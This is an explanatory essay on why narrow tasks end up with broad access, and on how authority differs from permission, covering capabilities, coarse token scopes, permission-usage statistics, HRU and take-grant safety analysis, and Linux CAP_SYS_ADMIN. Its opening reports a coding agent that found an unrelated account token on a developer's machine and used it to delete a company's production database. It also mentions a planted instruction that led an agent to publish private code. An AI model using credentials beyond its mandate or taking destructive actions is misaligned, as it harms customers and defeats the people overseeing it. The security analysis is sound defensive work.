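# Narrow Tasks That Require Broad Access, and How Authority Can Be Kept Smaller

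## What does it mean for a narrow task to need broad access?

Access control in computer security determines which people and programs may use which files, data and services. Its best-known rule, the principle of least privilege, is that each of them should have only the permissions its job needs. The rule is awkward to apply when a narrow task needs broad access. A backup program only has to keep a second copy of a disk, but to do so it must read every file on that disk, and a program that can read every file could also send every file to a stranger. This problem is decades old, but it has become more urgent as companies give working credentials to AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through tools. An agent may come across a powerful credential and use it for something nobody intended, as happened at a small software company in April 2026.

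### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. A coding agent (the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them.

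Crane posted the sequence of events, which took nine seconds, the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was on a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch, which it tried to fix by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. Deleting the volume required a token, a string that grants its holder certain permissions on a service. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach PocketOS's services. The agent sent the token to Railway's programming interface (API) with the command `volumeDelete`, and Railway's servers carried out the command without requiring confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the production database, which contained the live data of every customer.

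The backups attached to the volume were lost too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Crane announced the data's recovery that Sunday, and that both sides said the repair took thirty minutes after Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch. That figure leaves out the wait before the repair. By Crane's account, he had publicly tagged Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than thirty hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

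The command is undisputed, but the accounts differ on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway keeps a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume deletes them too. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that it also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the old API route had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The recovery supports Railway on the main point, that a recent copy survived, but this was little use to the customer, who had no way of knowing it.

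Accounts also differ on how the agent got the token. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. According to both Crane's post and Railway's own statement, the agent found it on a developer's machine, which means nobody decided that this agent should be able to delete storage. Crane later accepted part of the blame, and PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him as saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

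Railway's main fix was to the delete command. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had discovered this before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asks Railway to restore a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replies that API deletion is immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now also delays the deletion of backups and planned to review the page where customers create tokens.

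Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, objected that a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible account, whatever the real cause. That objection seems right, so the confession is best left out of the evidence, and it isn't needed to establish what the agent was able to do.

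### Permission, authority and mandate

*Access* is the ability to reach the files, systems, data or accounts that a job uses, whichever party in the system has that ability. A *permission* is a direct right, recorded in the system's rules, to perform an operation on a resource. *Authority* is broader than permission because it includes every effect a party can cause, directly or through others that act for it.

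The distinction between permission and authority comes from Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, which illustrates it with a file of user accounts, `/etc/passwd`. The system's rules allow Alice, but not Bob, to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he can learn everything in it, so he has authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to talk to him, and her actually passing the text along, which is behaviour that no list of permissions records.

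Even specialists have trouble with these words. Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, a thread on a mailing list about access control, rightly complained that "permission" and "authority" are nearly synonyms in ordinary English. Legal usage adds to the confusion, because an agent's authority in law is usually what the agent is *entitled* to do on someone's behalf. The coding agent had no authority in that sense to delete the database, but it did in Miller and Shapiro's sense, since the database was gone nine seconds later. Only their sense is useful for working out what can go wrong.

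Alan Karp, answering Nicol in the same thread, gave a more everyday example than the password file. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a home page, but the web server shows its contents to anyone who asks for the page, so every visitor has authority to see them. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets.

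In replies to Nicol, Karp also points out that a party's authority can change while its permissions stay the same, because authority depends on how the thing it invokes behaves. Railway's repair is an example. A token that could call `volumeDelete` in April could still call it in May, but instead of destroying a volume immediately, the call started a 48-hour delay during which the customer could stop the deletion. This reduced the token holder's authority without changing its permissions. Some danger remained, since a deletion that nobody notices for two days still goes through.

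Two more terms complete the set. A party's *mandate* is the effects that someone asked it, or sanctioned it, to cause. Its *excess authority* is whatever it can cause outside that mandate. Mark Miller used the phrase in the same thread for bugs in which the authority a participant actually has exceeds the intended amount. In symbols, let P be the permissions a party holds, A(P) the set of effects it can cause with them, and M its mandate. Then

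excess authority = A(P) − M,

that is, every effect in A(P) that is not in M. The notation A(P) is a slight simplification. As Bob's case shows, the set also depends on what other parties hold and how they behave.

PocketOS had two parties with excess authority: anyone who used the token for its intended purpose, and the agent that found it.

| | Someone managing domains with the token | The coding agent at the start of its task |
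|---|---|---|
| P | Every API operation open to the account holder, in every workspace | Reading files on the developer's machine, running commands, sending network requests |
| A(P) | Changing domains, altering settings, deleting volumes in staging and production | Everything its own permissions allow, plus everything the token allows, because the agent could read the token |
| M | Adding and removing custom domains | The changes in staging that the routine task called for |
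| A(P) − M | Everything except domain changes, including the deletion of production data | Among much else, the deletion of production data |

In the agent's column, P does not include production storage. A reviewer who checked the agent's permissions one at a time would have found the usual permissions of a coding tool. But the agent could reach the database because it could read a file containing a valid token, and Railway's API accepts such a token from anyone who presents it.

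M is harder to pin down than the table suggests, since people seldom write a mandate out in full. The agent may have been supposed to fix the credential mismatch, but Crane says that nobody asked it to delete anything, and that PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. Such rules only describe M and do not change A(P). An agent that obeyed them perfectly would have had the same authority and left most of it unused. Crane likewise calls the instructions that agent vendors rely on "advisory, not enforcing".

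### Least privilege and ambient authority

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard statement of the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage when a program has a bug, a person makes a mistake, or an attacker takes over either one.

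"Privilege" is ambiguous, however. Miller and Shapiro remark that it is unclear whether the principle means least permission or least authority, and that there is "an enormous difference" between the two. In the PocketOS case, someone checking for least permission would ask whether the coding agent needed to read files and run commands, which it did. To check for least authority, they would also have to ask what those files contained.

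Most software fails the authority test even without an exposed token. Miller and Shapiro's example is the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and key presses, and perhaps save a game. On the ordinary operating systems of their day, it ran with all the authority of the person playing, so it could have searched that person's email and sold what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, helped establish the term *ambient authority* for this kind of authority, which a program has because of whose account it runs under, whatever anyone asked it to do. The coding agent could likewise open the file with the token because it was running under the developer's account, which could read that file.

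A credential's label doesn't show how much access it gives. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker stole a credential at Railway in October 2026 that was intended only for build work, and found that another internal system accepted it as a trusted client's.

### Why the grant was so wide

Crane and Railway disagree most sharply about the token, and so about which kind of problem this was. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens cannot be narrowed by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", a reference to the Unix account with unrestricted access. Abdelwahab answered that Railway issued tokens at several levels. An account token reaches everything the customer has, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project and can be limited to one environment within it. PocketOS had the broadest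 kind. "The right scope existed," Abdelwahab wrote, but the page for creating tokens did not make clear which one to pick.

The Daily WTF created a project token and found that even that token can do anything within its environment, so a script that changes web addresses in production needs a token that can also delete production storage. Each side is therefore partly right. Although Crane's post denies it, Railway let customers limit a token to a project or environment. It did not let them limit a token to particular operations, which this job required. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but it would have saved the database only if PocketOS kept the database in a different project or environment from the services whose addresses the token managed.

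Three situations are tangled together in disputes like this one, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a narrower grant exists but nobody uses it, as when someone issues an account token where a project token would do. The cause is usually haste or a confusing form, and the fix is to choose more carefully or to make the narrower grant easier to choose. Railway now tells AI agents and other automated clients to "choose the narrowest token that does the job".

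That advice can't be followed when the system offers no narrower grant. In December 2026, Railway's *Public API* documentation still listed no token for domains alone. Outside applications that connect through a customer's login can request a role, such as viewer or member, on chosen projects or workspaces, but Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists nothing specific to domains. When mariocodesforfun, a customer on the support forum, asked for a read-only token, the reply was that tokens inherit the access of the user who makes them, so the way to get a weaker token is to invite a user with a weaker role. Railway's *Access groups* documentation advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to a workspace administrator's access.

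Other services have even coarser permissions. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that anyone who has the connection string for a Prisma Postgres database can read and write all of it, because Prisma has no credential limited to certain tables or to reading. A script that counts last week's orders therefore needs a credential that can also delete every order. Counting orders doesn't require that power, just as changing a web address doesn't require the power to wipe a disk. The access is broad because the provider offers no narrower permission, and providers can add narrower ones. In January, for instance, Cloudflare (2026) added a token permission that only allows ending users' sessions, so a tool with that one job no longer needs write access to an organisation's settings.

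The backup program differs from all of these because its job requires broad access. Even if an operating system could grant permission for one file at a time, the program would still need to read all the files, because a backup with gaps has failed. The same is true of a virus scanner, or a tool that searches a company's code for passwords left there by accident. Choosing or designing permissions more carefully would not remove the need for broad access in these cases.

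Such a program may need every permission it holds, and so satisfy least permission, but still have a great deal of excess authority, A(P) − M. Its mandate is to put a faithful copy in one particular store, but if it can also open network connections, its authority includes sending any file on the disk to anyone.

PocketOS is an example of the first two situations but not the last. Someone chose a token with broader access than necessary, and even the narrowest token available would have been too broad. The agent's staging task didn't need as much access as either token gave.

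Sometimes access cannot shrink, because the provider will not divide it or because the job really does use all of it. Authority can still be smaller, because access belongs to the job while authority belongs to a party. For example, a PocketOS employee with no Railway login might ask a colleague to add a web address. The change still uses a credential that could wipe the company's storage, but the employee can bring about only one kind of effect, provided that the colleague refuses every other kind of request. The general problem is whether software can dependably give the party doing the work less authority than the access the work uses, for backup programs and coding agents as well as for office colleagues.

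## Why do small jobs end up needing so much?

Access tends to be broad for one of four reasons: users may identify files to a program only by name, a service may offer permissions only in large units, the next task's needs may be unknown, or the job may cover everything on the machine. Each reason calls for a different remedy. The first affects even a command that copies a single file.

### Names instead of files

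Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that have the same result. The first is

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

When a user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt` into the shell, the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs, the shell starts the copying program, `cp`, and passes it only the two names, "foo.txt" and "bar.txt". To get at the files, `cp` has to request that the operating system open whatever those names refer to for that user, and the operating system checks whether the user's account may open them. The user could have typed any other names, so `cp` must be able to read every file the user can read and write every file the user can write. Miller and Shapiro conclude that `cp` runs with all of its user's authority over files and needs to, so even its *least* authority includes all of it.

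The second command is

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

When a user runs `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell interprets the angle brackets and opens `foo.txt` for reading and `bar.txt` for writing before the program `cat` starts. `cat` never receives the file names. It gets two file descriptors, which are numbers that stand for the open files, and the operating system lets only that process use them. `cat` copies everything from the first file to the second and then stops.

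Suppose the user's account can open 10,000 files. For this job, `cp` must be able to open any of them, while `cat` needs only the two that the shell has opened for it. On an ordinary Unix system `cat` is no safer in practice, because it also runs under the user's account and a tampered copy could open the other 9,998. But if an operating system took that ambient authority away from both programs, `cat` would still work and `cp` would fail.

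`cp` turns the name into a file itself, so it needs the power to look up anything. With `cat`, the shell does this, and the shell already acts for the user. In computer science, a *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use, and a file descriptor is close to being one.

This remedy works only if the caller can identify in advance which files the job will use. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, may start with one file, find the names of others inside it, and find more names inside those. The shell can't open them all beforehand because their names turn up only as the compiler reads each file.

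### Permissions in large units

A job that concerns one known resource can still come with access to hundreds, because the service grants access in bundles. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, where developers keep code in repositories, each with a list of "issues" (bug reports and requests). A coding assistant connects to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to find and call tools. The user logs it in with a "classic" personal access token that has the `repo` scope.

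The token lets the assistant use roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on any repository the user can access. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools. If the user can access 50 repositories, the job needs two of the roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository that the token allows.

GitHub also issues fine-grained tokens, which a user can restrict to reading one repository. Parkinson and colleagues say that such a token would have prevented a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. A user who picks the classic token therefore makes much the same mistake as PocketOS did with its account token.

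*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) compared services that automatically build and test a project's code whenever someone changes it. Two of these services, Travis CI and CircleCI, asked for read-only access to code on Bitbucket and GitLab, which compete with GitHub. On GitHub, the smallest permission they could request was the `repo` scope, which gave full access to all of the user's public and private repositories. The job was the same on all three sites, so the extra access must have come from how GitHub divided up its permissions, not from what the job required.

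A permission can also be too broad because it goes to a whole group of programs when only one needs it. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds, a project defines jobs that each run a series of steps. Many steps run ready-made components, called actions, that strangers have published. A project can set permissions separately for each job, but Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) object in *Granite* that all the actions within a job share them. If one action publishes a release and another checks the spelling of the documentation, the spelling checker can publish releases too. The developers could put the two actions in separate jobs, but GitHub starts every job on a new virtual machine, so they would have to transfer files between the jobs.

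### Tasks that nobody can foresee

Finer-grained permissions help only if whoever grants them knows what the worker will have to do. A general-purpose worker, such as an office assistant or a coding agent, usually gets access before it gets its tasks.

Number the tasks it may receive from 1 to n, and let Nᵢ be the set of permissions that task i needs. A fixed grant G that never holds up any of the tasks must contain all of these sets:

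G = N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₙ

During task i, the permissions in G − Nᵢ serve no purpose. That set is empty for every task only if all the tasks need exactly the same permissions.

The user with 50 repositories has given the agent 100 permissions, counting read and write access to each repository separately. If each task concerns one repository, the agent needs one permission to answer a question about the code and two to fix a bug, so at least 98 are unused at any given moment. Yet removing any permission would block some future task. An attacker who takes control of the agent while it is answering a question gets all 100.

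The owner could instead give the agent very few permissions at first and add more on request. But every request interrupts somebody, and Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases just to get on with their work. They suggest charging the agent for permissions it holds beyond a small baseline, but haven't tested this yet.

### Jobs that are broad in themselves

None of this would reduce how much a backup program has to read. Giving it open files instead of file names doesn't help when it needs all of them, and its task is the same every night. But it needs broad access only for reading, because copying a disk doesn't require the power to alter it. Even here, the access the job demands can be distinguished from the access that comes from the way the system is built.

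Malware scanners are the hardest case of this type, because they must watch nearly everything that happens on a computer and be able to stop it. On Windows, their makers have also run part of each scanner inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A failure there can crash the whole machine, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and keep running.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Winaero's *Microsoft Moves Antivirus and EDR Apps Out of Windows Kernel* reports that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, and the trade publication SecurityWeek puts the losses at billions of dollars. SecurityWeek attributes the crash to inadequate testing of the update, and its severity to the product's use of kernel drivers, which are software that runs inside the kernel.

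Whether a scanner has to run in the kernel is a separate question from whether it has to see everything. Microsoft concedes in *What's next* (2026) that some security functions historically required kernel code because Windows gave vendors no other way to provide them. Sophos, a CrowdStrike competitor, has described five kernel drivers in its Windows product. Two intercept file and process activity, and two intercept network activity. The fifth starts early in the boot process, and Windows required Sophos to supply it in order to register the product as an antivirus.

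After the outage, Microsoft set out to give security products an alternative to running in the Windows kernel. It met the vendors in September 2024 and launched a wider resilience programme that November. The Stack's *Microsoft to nudge EDR out of the kernel* reported in June 2025 that a private preview would begin the following month. Geller reported in Cybersecurity Dive that everyone involved seemed to recognise how hard it would be to rewrite the products' connections to Windows without losing security or speed.

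The result, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. A security product can now run as an ordinary program and have Windows notify it of activity in areas such as files, processes and the registry (where Windows keeps its settings). It can also have Windows block that activity.

This work still has to be done inside the kernel. *WESP* (DbgMan, 2026), an analysis of the new platform, describes a Microsoft kernel driver that contains no detection rules of its own. Security products upload their rules to the driver, which applies them, for example by blocking a program from starting. Kernel access has therefore moved from many vendors' drivers to one of Microsoft's, and a vendor that relies on that driver needs less permission than before.

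The vendor's authority shrinks less than its permission does, because it can still learn about activity across the machine and stop programs from running, as the job requires. A badly written rule could therefore still do a lot of damage, and Microsoft has recovery mechanisms for rules that cause trouble during startup. If a vendor removes its own drivers, mistakes in its code can no longer crash the kernel. Everyone who uses the platform now depends on the quality of Microsoft's driver instead, which is probably an improvement, since there is one driver to get right instead of dozens.

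Few customers have this protection yet. Microsoft's schedule lists only Sophos Endpoint and Bitdefender's free antivirus for the end of 2026, with CrowdStrike's Falcon to follow in the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel-level protection, which suggests its drivers will stay. The platform also doesn't seem to cover everything vendors do in the kernel. Two of the five drivers Sophos described are for network traffic, but neither Microsoft's description of the first release nor DbgMan's list of the events the driver handles mentions it.

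So a scanner needs to see a lot to do its job, but at least a good part of the reason it ran in the kernel was the interface available to it. That wasn't obvious until somebody built a different interface, and the same may be true of other jobs that now seem to need access to everything.

### How much permission goes unused

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures to show how rarely anyone achieves least privilege. In one vendor's analysis of several clouds, identities used only 1 percent of their permissions, and in a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, 99.8 percent were over-privileged. Neither figure measures how much permission the work needed.

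The first comes from a Microsoft blog post (2023) summarising its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. An "identity" here is any account, whether a person's or a program's, that can hold permissions. Microsoft used more than 500 risk assessments to compare the permissions identities held with the permissions they used, across Amazon's, Google's and its own cloud services. It was also selling a product for trimming unused permissions, which the report recommends, so it had a reason to stress the gap.

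Some of that gap comes from inactive accounts rather than overly broad grants to working ones. More than 60 percent of the identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. If the 1 percent is an average over all identities, which is unclear from the report, the active ones used an average of about 2.5 percent of their permissions. An abandoned account is dangerous, and the remedy is to delete it, but it isn't evidence of how much access a job requires.

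The percentage of permissions used is also low partly because the total is so large. The three cloud services together define more than 40,000 permissions, and over half of the identities were "super admins" with access to everything. An administrator who held all 40,000 and regularly used 400, which is a lot, would still be using only 1 percent of them. But the gap is too wide to be explained by the large total alone. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on more than 150 organisations, found that over 90 percent of identities used less than 5 percent of the permissions they held.

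The GitHub figure comes from Koishybayev and colleagues, who collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. At the time, GitHub let a workflow read and write the repository unless its developers set other permissions in a `permissions` field. Only 900 workflows, or 0.2 percent, had the field. The researchers classified the other 99.8 percent, which kept the default, as over-privileged.

The study didn't check whether each workflow needed write access. The researchers argued from principle that automated builds should seldom have to change a project's code, which is reasonable, but their sample probably overrepresented the exceptions. They found repositories by looking for activity from the account GitHub uses for automated actions, and they acknowledge that this favours workflows that are expected to modify the repository. Developers had also had little time to react to GitHub's finer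 permissions for workflows, which were introduced in 2021, because the search for repositories ended in July of that year.

The study is a good measure of how seldom people change a default. GitHub has since made read-only access the default for new repositories and organisations, which helps people who would never have looked at the setting. GitHub also says that a significant number of workflows still have full write access they don't need, so the problem Koishybayev and colleagues described was real even if 99.8 percent overstates it. In 2024, Legit Security reported in *Announcing The State of GitHub Actions Security Report* that 86 percent of workflows did not limit their token's permissions. That number is harder to interpret than the older one, because a workflow without explicit limits in a newer repository may have only read access anyway.

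Microsoft recommends setting permissions according to past activity. Revoking permissions that nobody has used lately works well for abandoned accounts, but it can remove access that a worker with varied tasks will need. Suppose the agent with 50 repositories gets one task a day, each in a repository chosen at random. The chance that it leaves a particular repository untouched for 90 days is (49/50)⁹⁰, or about 16 percent, so an audit at that point would typically find about eight repositories unused. If the owner revoked access to those, roughly one in six of the agent's next tasks would fail. Rarely used permissions, such as permission to restore a lost disk, can also be the ones that matter most in an emergency.

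An agent's use of a permission doesn't prove that it needs it, either. The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume, so an audit that relied on activity logs would have listed its permission to do so as active. Parkinson and colleagues similarly argue that when an agent repeatedly asks for a permission, this is evidence that its work calls for it, but not that it would be safe for the agent to hold it permanently.

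Such percentages also count every permission equally, although Microsoft rated more than half of the 40,000 as high-risk. An identity that has lost 99 percent of its permissions may be hardly any safer if one of the remaining permissions lets it grant itself the rest.

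## How can one tell whether a permission amounts to full control?

A permission can give its holder much more power than its name suggests if the holder can use it to get other permissions. A party that can change who holds which rights can add to its own. A party that can run code under another account, or read that account's password, can do whatever that account can do. Permissions also combine across programs, so two that look harmless may together give their holder full control. A reviewer therefore has to work out what the whole set of permissions could lead to, a problem computer scientists have studied since the 1970s.

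### The access matrix and the safety question

The usual starting point is the access matrix, a table that Butler Lampson introduced in 1971. It has a row for every *subject*, meaning an active party such as a user or a running program, and a column for every *object*, meaning anything a subject can act on, including other subjects. Each cell lists the rights that one subject has over one object. In an example from Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, Sam has created two files and has let Joe run one and read the other:

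| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | | | own | own |
| Joe | | | execute | read |

The matrix changes as people create and share files. Harrison and colleagues represent each kind of change as a command, which checks that certain rights are in certain cells and then carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Sam shared Data through a command that checks whether the first party owns the file and, if so, enters "read" in the second party's cell.

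Before sharing Data with Joe, Sam might want to know who else could end up reading it. In this system only an owner can share a file, and no command transfers ownership, so Joe can't pass his right to read it to anyone. But if another command let anyone who can read a file share it, Joe could give that right to everybody.

Harrison and colleagues call this the safety question: whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, could put a particular right in a cell that didn't have it before. They thought users should at least be able to find this out before giving a right away. To tell whether a permission amounts to full control, one asks a narrower question, whether a particular party could ever obtain administrator rights over a particular system.

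### Why no test works for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for all systems of this kind. They did this by showing that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

In this construction, each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which records the order of the cells. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state is also a right of this kind, held by the subject for the cell being read. Each instruction of the machine has a corresponding command that checks for the required state and symbol, deletes both, enters the new symbol, and enters the new state one cell to the left or right. When the machine moves past the last cell used so far, a command creates another subject.

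Running the commands therefore reproduces the machine's computation step by step. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every matrix and set of commands whether a right will appear. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected two errors in the 1976 paper and proved that the narrower question, about one subject and one object, is also undecidable.

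The proof depends on commands that can create new subjects without limit. If the commands can't create anything, there are only finitely many possible matrices, and a computer could in principle check them all. But ten subjects, ten objects and four rights allow 2⁴⁰⁰ matrices, and Harrison and colleagues showed that even without creation, the problem is probably too hard to solve efficiently in general.

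Miller and Shapiro point out that the result shows only that it is possible, and in their words "depressingly easy", to design a set of rules for which safety is undecidable. They complain that people cite it as proof that safety is never decidable, and they list three protection systems that researchers had proved decidable. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable wherever owners decide who may use their files. They give an algorithm that decides safety for one well-known scheme of that type, with a running time that grows with the cube of the input size.

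Harrison and colleagues had themselves warned against the misreading. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, though they admitted such systems are not very realistic. Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

Someone designing a permission system can therefore choose rules for which the safety question has an answer. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) explain in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that informal reasoning is a poor way to find that answer, because simple rules can interact in extremely complex ways and a vague argument misses subtleties that an attacker can exploit.

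### The take-grant model

The best-known model with a fast answer is the take-grant model, which draws a system as a graph. The nodes are subjects and objects, and an arrow from one node to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Besides ordinary rights such as reading and writing, there are two special ones, *take* and *grant*. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out the four rules by which a subject x can change the graph:

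- Take: if x has the take right over y, and y has some right over z, x can acquire that right over z.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, and x has some right over z, x can give that right to y.
- Create: x can add a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can delete any of its own rights over another node.

In practice, a take right often means being able to run code under another account or read credentials stored in a file. Objects can't apply rules, but they can hold rights that others can take, as a file does when it contains a password.

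Suppose we want to know whether x can ever acquire a right, call it α, over y. If x doesn't already have it, some node s must have it, and the graph must contain a route by which the right can travel from s to x. Such a route has up to three parts:

- At one end, some subject must be able to extract the right from s, either because it is s or because a chain of take arrows leads from it to s.
- At the other end, some subject must be able to deliver the right to x, either because it is x or because a chain of take arrows followed by one grant arrow leads from it to x.
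- In between, the two subjects must belong to the same *island* or to islands joined by *bridges*. An island is a group of subjects connected by take or grant arrows, whichever way the arrows point. A bridge is a path of take and grant arrows, in one of a few permitted patterns, that joins subjects in two islands.

If the route exists, x can acquire the right. Otherwise, no sequence of steps will work, however many new nodes the subjects create. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) showed that the time needed to search a graph for such a route grows only in proportion to the graph's size.

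The model is fast because it is inflexible. A subject with a grant right over another subject can give that subject any right it holds itself, so the model cannot express a rule such as "may pass on reading but not writing". Still, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, Bishop's doctoral thesis, concluded that an extended version of the model could find security flaws in existing systems.

### A deployment program that reaches administrator rights

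Consider a made-up company with a deployment program (D), whose only job is to install new versions of a monitoring service (M). The service reads a credential file (F). There is also an administrator account (A), and a user directory (U) that records who has which rights on every system in the company. The graph has five nodes and four arrows:

| Arrow | Right | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| D → M | take | D installs M's code, so it can choose what runs under M's account |
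| M → F | take | M needs the credentials in the file to do its monitoring |
| F → A | take | An employee once saved the administrator's password in the file |
| A → U | administer | The administrator account manages everyone's rights |

D has one right, and it looks modest. But D can apply the take rule three times:

1. D takes "take over F" from M. It can now read the credential file, because code that D chose is running under M's account.
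2. D takes "take over A" from F. It now has the administrator's password and can act as the administrator.
3. D takes "administer U" from A. It can now give itself any right in the company.

Nobody else had to do anything. An auditor who looked up D's permissions would have found one entry, for installing a monitoring service.

Deleting any of the four arrows would break the chain, but somebody's work depends on each of them except F → A, the saved password. Without that arrow, D can still take whatever else is in the file, but no take or grant arrow connects A to any other node, and A is the only node with the right to administer U. The test then shows that D can never obtain that right. If D has already taken its own copy of the right over A, deleting the password from the file does not remove that copy, so the company must also change the password.

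PocketOS had an arrow much like F → A, in the form of the file where the agent found the account token.

### Linux capabilities and the new root

Linux has the same problem with the root account. A web server traditionally needed root's power to use a low-numbered network port, so an attacker who took over the server got the rest of root's power as well. *Linux capabilities* divide that power into units that an administrator can grant separately. (They are unrelated to capabilities in the sense of unforgeable references.) In an example from SANS ISC, a site that reports on security threats, the server has only the Linux capability for opening low-numbered ports, so an attacker who takes it over directly gains no other privileged action.

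Many of the other units are less well contained. In *False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution*, Brad Spengler (2011) examined the 35 Linux capabilities that existed then and found that 20 could lead to full root privileges. Some of the routes worked on ordinary systems, while others depended on circumstances such as what else was running.

The broadest Linux capability is `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which covers mounting file systems, changing the machine's name, administering many device drivers and much else. Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, found that 451 of the 1,167 capability checks in the Linux 3.2 source code were for this one. Kerrisk called it "the new root", because a hostile program that has it can gain all the others in several ways. Privileged programs are also most likely to need this capability, because so many operations require it.

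`CAP_SYS_ADMIN` became this broad without anyone planning it. A developer who adds a privileged feature to the kernel has to choose a Linux capability to control it, and when Kerrisk wrote, developers had little guidance and no central coordination. System administrators would probably use the new feature, so the name `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` looked like a safe choice. In Linux 2.2, which introduced capabilities, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` accounted for 23 of 147 checks, or 16 percent. By Linux 3.2 the comparable figure, which leaves out device drivers and less common processors, was 30 percent.

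Kerrisk recommended moving some of the powers of `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` into smaller units. Developers had already created `CAP_SYSLOG` for operations on the system log, and they have since added three more, according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*. Linux 5.8 introduced `CAP_PERFMON`, for measuring performance, and `CAP_BPF`, for loading small programs into the kernel. Linux 5.9 introduced `CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE`, for saving a running program and resuming it later. But `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` still permits everything these three do, so the change helps only when someone switches a program to a smaller unit.

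The problem had been getting worse before those three arrived. Kerrisk (2019), in a comment on *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, reported that just over 45 percent of all capability checks in Linux 5.2 were for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, up from 38 percent in Linux 3.2. The manual now urges kernel developers to avoid `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` if they can. It also advises them to reuse an existing capability unless there is a compelling reason to create one, partly because the system has room for only 64 and already lists 41.

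Some people doubt that splitting root's powers further is worthwhile. A reader replying to Kerrisk under the name tialaramex argued that forty Linux capabilities that are each equivalent to root are no better than ten, or one. An attacker needs only one of them to gain full control, and administrators may feel safer than they are. On this view, developers should split off only powers that are useful separately and can't be used to gain root.

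Another reader, giraffedata, replied that security against attackers isn't the only purpose of Linux capabilities. Giraffedata used them mainly to stop a process from accidentally using a privilege it was never meant to have. For example, a process that could change another user's files by switching to that user's account still couldn't change them by mistake.

The replies to Spengler extend this defence to some attacks. Many bugs only let an attacker make a program do one wrong thing, such as writing to the wrong file, rather than run arbitrary code. If the program runs as root, that one write may be enough to take over the machine. The write fails if the program has only a Linux capability that doesn't override file permissions, even if someone with full control of the program could use that capability to become root.

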